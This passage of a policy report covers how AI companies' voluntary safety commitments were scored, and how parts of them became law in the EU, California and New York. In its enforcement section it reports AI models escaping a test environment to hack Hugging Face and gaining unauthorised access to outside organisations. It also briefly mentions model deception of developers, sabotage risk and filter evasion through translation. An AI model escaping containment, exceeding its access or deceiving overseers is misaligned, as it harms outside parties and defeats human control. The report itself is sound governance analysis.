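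Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies could not meet "their most basic safety and transparency commitments", they were releasing models too quickly. If they kept failing, he said, lawmakers would have to write enforceable requirements. The Gemini case supports his point about enforceable requirements better than his point about releasing models too quickly. Google may have tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results, but without a report nobody outside the company could tell.

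### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive attempt to score every signatory of the White House pledges on every promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers all sixteen companies, including Apple, and uses evidence that was public by 31 December 2024. Scoring them all is useful because a few well-known lapses could give a misleading picture of how companies behave overall.

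The pledges mix specific actions with general aims, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' wording. "Red-teaming", for example, became three indicators: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover the listed risks. The researchers scored sixteen companies on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. A company received 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. News stories, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

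Meta's score on insider threats shows how this worked. The pledge to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. For the second, the researchers looked through what Meta had published about its models and policies. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what Meta had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. They did not find sufficient evidence of an insider-threat programme, so Meta received 0. It also received 0 on the other two, so it scored 0% for weight security.

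If Meta had been running a good programme all along, publishing a convincing description of it in December 2024 would have raised its score on the commitment from 0 to 1 out of 3, or 33%. The average for all sixteen companies would have risen by about two percentage points, even though Meta's weights would have been no safer than before.

The companies averaged 53% across the whole rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at that time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, with at least 60% each. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its low score is weaker evidence of its willingness to comply than a low score for IBM or Nvidia would be.

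The sixteen companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, and eleven scored zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of the points awarded, about eight of a possible 48 across three indicators. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly reported to governments that companies had done best at keeping earlier voluntary promises on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting weights.

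Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a lack of published evidence does not mean that eleven companies left their weights unguarded. A company might reasonably keep quiet about how it watches its own staff for spies, and it may not be free to disclose what it has told a government. Wang and colleagues also point out that some promises were a poor fit for some signatories, since a few of the companies that promised to protect model weights largely do not develop models.

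Even so, Wang and colleagues had good reasons to score silence as zero. The companies had made their promises with considerable publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. Using only what companies published also treated them equally, because each could raise its score by disclosing more. If companies had been given the benefit of the doubt, one that did nothing would have scored as well as one that did everything in secret. Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could disclose something more without harming their security, reputation or profits. That seems right for weight security too, since a company could confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without describing how to evade it.

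The 17% is therefore best read as a measure of how much outsiders could verify. That is still a serious finding, because a voluntary system was meant to rely on public scrutiny instead of enforcement.

A high score, such as OpenAI's 83%, doesn't show that the White House pledge changed what a company did. The researchers' search went back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. The highest-scoring companies were also large developers with public reputations to protect, and might have tested and documented their models anyway. The study can't separate the pledge's effect from these other causes because it doesn't compare what companies did before and after signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future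 pledges report after about six months on what they did for each one, partly to show whether the pledges changed anything.

These scores are now out of date. The evidence stops almost six weeks before the Paris deadline, so Meta got no credit for the framework it published on 3 February 2025. Since then the companies have replaced nearly all the models in question, and several have rewritten their policies more than once.

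### Two ways to grade a framework

By 2025 raters could assess the companies' frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve published documents with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gave a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

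Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Although Anthropic had all nine of METR's elements, its score was low because SaferAI asked for much more than that. One criterion was whether a company had defined the probability and severity of harm it would tolerate, and every company scored below 25% on it.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These gaps are harder to excuse than the missing risk tolerances. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic, but risk officers and internal audits have long been standard at banks and airlines.

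SaferAI's researchers accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field, so they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. This comparison is more useful than the one with nuclear power, because a company cannot easily dismiss a measure as impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

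SaferAI based its rating criteria on a risk-management framework that its own staff helped to write, and a company with a different approach could reasonably object to them. Because the raters looked only at documents, a company could also score well by writing promises that it then ignored, and a careful company would score badly if its document was short.

The Future of Life Institute also tries to assess conduct. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Staff collected public evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The institute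 converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across areas.

The table compares the new grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. The last two columns show each company's July 2026 grade for safety frameworks alone and whether it had kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

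| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Seoul promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | Kept |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | Kept |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | Kept |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | Not kept |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | Did not sign |
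| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | Kept, after a draft |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | Not kept |

Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, has almost the same overall score as Alibaba, which did not. Mistral also signed but came last, below DeepSeek, which had not signed. Four companies are too few to prove anything, and three of them work under Chinese rules that the reviewers took into account. Still, there is no evidence here that signing makes a company more careful if it doesn't then write a framework.

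The index is also one of the few sources on whether companies follow their published frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had substantially implemented its framework, meaning that most of the policies and safeguards were in operation, and the index lists Meta the same way. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, more than a year after the Paris deadline. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report, so a company that reports its work as in progress may be more candid than one that claims substantial implementation.

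Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 between two editions whose indicators and panels differed slightly. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safe conduct, such as whether a company answered the survey or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

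Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify, and several of the safeguards the index credits work only when the developer runs the model itself. The complaint is fair for parts of the index, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta published one in 2025 while also releasing open models.

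Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the July index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The overall scores are weak evidence for this. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, but mostly because of xAI and DeepSeek. The written comments are better evidence, because in them the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause.

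Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks even rose, from C+ to B-, over a period in which it dropped its promise to pause. The experts may have thought that its more detailed policy and its commitment to outside audits made up for dropping the promise. Because an average can hide a broken promise, anyone who wants to know whether a company kept a particular one has to check it directly.

Anthropic ranks first in both ratings among the companies they both cover, and even the best documents fall well short of what the raters want. The ratings are not fully independent. For its section on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, and the institute's own panel did only the grading.

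### The G7's attempt at regular disclosure

All these raters had to rely on what companies chose to publish. The G7, a group of large democracies, tried to make disclosure more regular. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct later that year. The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks, reducing them and reporting publicly on what their systems can do. Google was among the companies that promised to follow it, so Fortune counted the code among the promises at stake over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

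At first, the code had no way of showing whether anyone was following it. The OECD developed a questionnaire, tested it in the summer of 2024, and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, marks on AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

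The first deadline for submitting reports to the OECD was in mid-April 2025. The OECD published 19 reports at the beginning of May, and five more organisations had joined by late November. Of the 24, nine were Japanese and seven American. They included telecommunications operators, IT service companies and three firms with fewer than ten employees. Many of these organisations would never have been invited to Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral, which had been invited to Seoul, had filed none.

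Answers to the common questionnaire vary too much to make companies easy to compare. The reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some answered as AI developers and others as AI users, and several marked questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues found that this flexibility attracted a wide range of participants but made their reports harder to compare. Nobody checks the answers, and the researchers recommend stronger verification.

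Some of the benefit of reporting comes from preparing the report. To answer the questions, a large company has to get its security, policy and research teams to agree on what they do, and a small one may discover that it has no process to describe. But Bogen and colleagues doubt that public reporting alone can ensure good risk management.

A report about a whole company is also a poor substitute for a report about a model. The first deadline fell in the same month as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google could have answered all 39 questions truthfully without revealing who had tested that model or when. A model card published on the day of release is far more useful for finding that out.

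The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year but cannot make them do so, so a company whose practices have worsened since its last report can choose not to file another.

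## 2025 and 2026: parts of the voluntary promises become law

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, turns several of the Seoul promises into legal duties (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One reason the legislature gave was that, although the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The European Union had begun legislating earlier, and New York followed. None of the three laws sets a level of danger above which a company must not build or release a model.

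### Europe: a legal duty and a voluntary way to meet it

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

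The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

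Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is much more demanding than the Seoul text. A signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. For the main risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or its safeguards fail.

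By the time the model goes on sale, the company must normally give the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report includes the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. After release, the company must usually give independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In 2023, British officials had only suggested something like this.

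Signatories to the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code relies mainly on scrutiny by officials who can read the full documents, rather than on public scrutiny as the Seoul commitments did.

The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough such officials. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for roughly 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

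### Who signed the Code, and what staying out costs

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

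The other eleven Seoul signatories are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The others have not necessarily refused, because some may not offer a model in Europe powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

Companies are not fined for refusing to sign the Code, but they must still comply with the Act. Meta has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity, since the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Refusing therefore mainly means spending more time and legal work on compliance and losing some benefit of the doubt, which is a modest burden for a company of Meta's size if it avoids commitments it dislikes.

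### California: a company must keep its own rules

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue therefore needs no framework, but it must still publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

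California now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If a company ignores its framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue it, for up to $1 million per violation. The company still chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and no official has to approve them.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. Another is the risk from the company's own use of its models, which critics had said the Seoul text left out. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

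A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part no later than the day it deploys a frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation. If this law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google probably could not have waited until weeks after the release to publish the model card. It would also have had to disclose how far outside testers were involved, though perhaps not their names.

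SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). This affects the dispute over marginal risk, because Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, could not dismiss its model's biological advice just because a competitor's model already gave it. The relevant comparison would be with a search engine, which makes the model's effect look much larger. Larkfield could still set its own threshold above that level.

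A company could also move the threshold. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The wording appears to let the company change the policy first and explain later, but the explanation is now compulsory, and a knowingly false one could lead to a penalty.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the law by dropping safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

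### New York: nearly the same law, with a regulator

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law.

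The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Unlike California's law, the Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules as well as enforce them.

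| | EU AI Act, with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| Framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published, with limited redactions | Published |
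| Report on each model | To the AI Office, normally by release | To the public, by release | Public disclosures modelled on California's |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as announced in December 2025 |
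| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

### From the Seoul promises to the statutes

The next table matches the main Seoul commitments to provisions of the Code and SB 53. The subdivisions in the last column are all in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code.

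| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | II: set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measure 4.1: measurable tiers and a safety margin | (a)(2): describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
| Mitigations | III: explain how the company will choose and apply them | Measures 5.1, 6.1 and 6.2: apply safeguards that withstand attack, and meet a stated security goal | (a)(3) and (a)(7): describe mitigations and the security of weights |
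| Following the framework | VI: adhere to the earlier paragraphs | Measure 1.2: implement the framework | (a): implement and comply with it |
| Transparency | VII and VIII: report publicly, and explain any role for outsiders | Measures 7.1 to 7.7: report to the AI Office; Measure 10.2: publish summaries where necessary | (a) and (c): publish the framework and a report on each model |
| Halting | IV: do not develop or deploy if risk stays above the threshold | Measure 4.2: proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No duty; (a)(4) covers only how the company reviews risks before deciding to deploy |

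Measure 4.2 is stricter than its Seoul equivalent in some respects. It expressly covers a company's own use of a model, and it requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market if necessary. But only signatories have promised this, and each judges whether its risks are acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The Act also lets the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Officials can therefore act against a dangerous model on the European market, but this power does not oblige a company to stop building one.

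California law holds a company to a promise to halt only if the company puts one in its framework, and only until the company takes it out. Legislators in both California and New York had tried to go further. New York's RAISE bill of June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024.

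Other promises also remain voluntary. Neither state requires a company to give a government institute a model before release, so Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on companies' willingness to provide access. No statute requires companies to keep the White House pledges to prioritise research on societal risks and to develop AI for problems such as climate change. The pledge on watermarks, however, now has a counterpart in EU law, which has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2026.

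### Does the law reward a weak framework?

A company that can be penalized only for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. If Larkfield's framework forbade release when red-teamers got past the filter in more than 1% of attempts, releasing the model would violate it, because they succeeded in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5%. A rival with an identical filter could release its model with little legal risk if its framework promised only "robust safeguards". Larkfield's lawyers would probably advise it to delete the 1% limit.

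SB 53 limits this in several ways. A framework that omits any of the ten subjects does not comply. A company must publicly justify material changes to its framework, and journalists, customers and competitors can compare the old wording with the new. It must also summarise the results of its assessments at each release, even if its policy is vague.

The best defense of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence for stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and government bodies verify the companies' claims. It says that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" and that California still has choices to make, including how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. New York's regulator could use its rule-making power to demand more detail, and the EU's Code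 of Practice already calls for measurable risk tiers.

These replies make an empty framework unlikely, but they do less to protect a precise promise. A prosecutor could prove that a company had broken a promise such as "We will stop if the failure rate exceeds 1%", and the only thing in SB 53 that discourages the company from softening it is the need to explain the change. The 2026 frameworks offer only limited evidence that the law has this effect. Meta softened its wording on halting three months after SB 53 took effect, but Google DeepMind's policy became mostly stricter in the same month, and both companies had other reasons to revise. The small penalty also counts against the theory, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The cost and publicity of a lawsuit are more likely to influence the drafting.

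### Enforcement so far

Regulators faced their first difficult cases after two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

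The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office had judged those documents insufficient. If the report is right, this clearly illustrates what a statute adds to a voluntary request.

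The Act may not apply to a model's escape during testing, however. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's powers. The voluntary Code would still cover such an escape. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

California has also sued OpenAI, though the claims described by news organisations rest on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed the suit on 16 November. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating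 the state's Unfair Competition Law. He seeks $2,500 per violation, monitoring and secure testing (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

SB 53's incident rules do not fit the case well. Most of the events a developer must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Code, by contrast, calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

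Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls while it missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court finds this deceptive, companies could face penalties under ordinary consumer law for some false safety assurances, including voluntary ones.

### Washington and the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the administration's aim of avoiding "50 discordant" state standards. Companies can fairly complain that one incident could require reports to California, New York and the EU on three different timetables.

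An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs a court to strike the law down, or a valid federal rule or statute that pre-empts (overrides) it. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting.

Hochul signed New York's final amendments more than three months after the order. Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar approach, and in November 2026 they were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. Federal AI bills were pending in Congress at the time. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them with equivalent duties, American developers' frameworks will again be largely voluntary in the United States, though the companies will still have to report to the European Commission on the models they sell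 in the EU.

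## February 2026: New Delhi changes the subject and Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to TIME, the AI summits began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. By the fourth, in New Delhi, they had largely moved on to other subjects. The promises companies made there concern how people use AI and how well it works across languages and cultures. Five days later, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, which had helped inspire the Seoul commitments.

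### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine participants: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Only the first five had signed in Seoul.

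Under the first commitment, companies analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings (Fortune, 2026). The Indian government wanted evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*), covers testing models in different languages and cultural settings.

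The New Delhi commitments, which Fortune called "safety commitments", have little in common with Seoul's. In Seoul, companies promised to identify intolerable risks and hold back any model that posed them, while in New Delhi they promised to gather information. As the Indian government describes the commitments, companies don't have to act on what they learn. For example, a company that finds its model gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English can leave the model unchanged and still meet its commitment.

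Tests in more languages could still reduce severe risks if companies also ran them on their safeguards. At Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, red-teamers got past the filter in 3 of 200 attempts. Suppose they had written only in English, and the same requests in Tamil would have succeeded 30 times in 200. An attacker with translation software could then get past the filter 15% of the time, not 1.5%.

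Vaishnaw presented the commitments as part of a Global South-led approach to AI governance, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. India had a fair complaint about the earlier summits. The Seoul signatories came from six countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and testing a model for biological weapons risks does not improve it for people whose language it handles badly. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said it was good for the world if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China. He thought India was rejecting that view more confidently than any other country.

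The American delegation objected to the older agenda for different reasons. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted each country to govern AI according to its own needs, and he accepted that people would not trust AI without some rules to protect them.

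His objection to global governance did not strictly apply to the Seoul commitments, which are promises companies made about their own models. But it did mean that the US government, with eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories based in its country, was unlikely to use the summits to hold companies to those commitments. The United States nevertheless joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, according to Brookings, after refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The New Delhi text was easier to accept because its principles, as described in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, were voluntary and mostly concerned access, trust and shared benefits.

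### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on promises to apply a stricter AI Safety Level (ASL) if a model reached a certain level of ability. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Under this commitment, the company would stop training or deploying such models if the safeguards were not ready.

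The promise had an exception for competitors, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trace through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

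Anthropic also adjusted the policy when it found parts of it hard to follow. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the security standard had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights. Anthropic disclosed all these changes, which were small and had plausible reasons, but they show how easily a company can change a rule it wrote itself.

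### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved several former promises into the second group.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training and deployment, unless the exception for competitors applies | Delay in two specified situations |
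| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's work | Threshold raised to a doubling of the pace of AI progress; a "strong argument" for safety is an industry recommendation |
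| Safety levels for future models | Two levels beyond current abilities | Dropped as "overly rigid" |

Both remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one of them is careless.

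Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research at a convenient moment, when it was close to triggering the duty attached to the old one. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and replaced the duty with one that would apply later. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, so it had not simply avoided the work the old duty required.

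Anthropic's main unconditional promise is to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with equally strong ones. The current protections include filters, limits on who can use a less restricted model, and security for the model weights. Anthropic also still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, channels for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

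Much of the rest of version 3.0 is about publishing more. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". One was to become better than all its bug bounty participants combined at finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bounties on biological weapons filters. This goal is easier to check than the Seoul promise of "sufficient resources", although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

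Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and its riskier internal ones. It must estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about models with unintended goals into separate claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known problems is low. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

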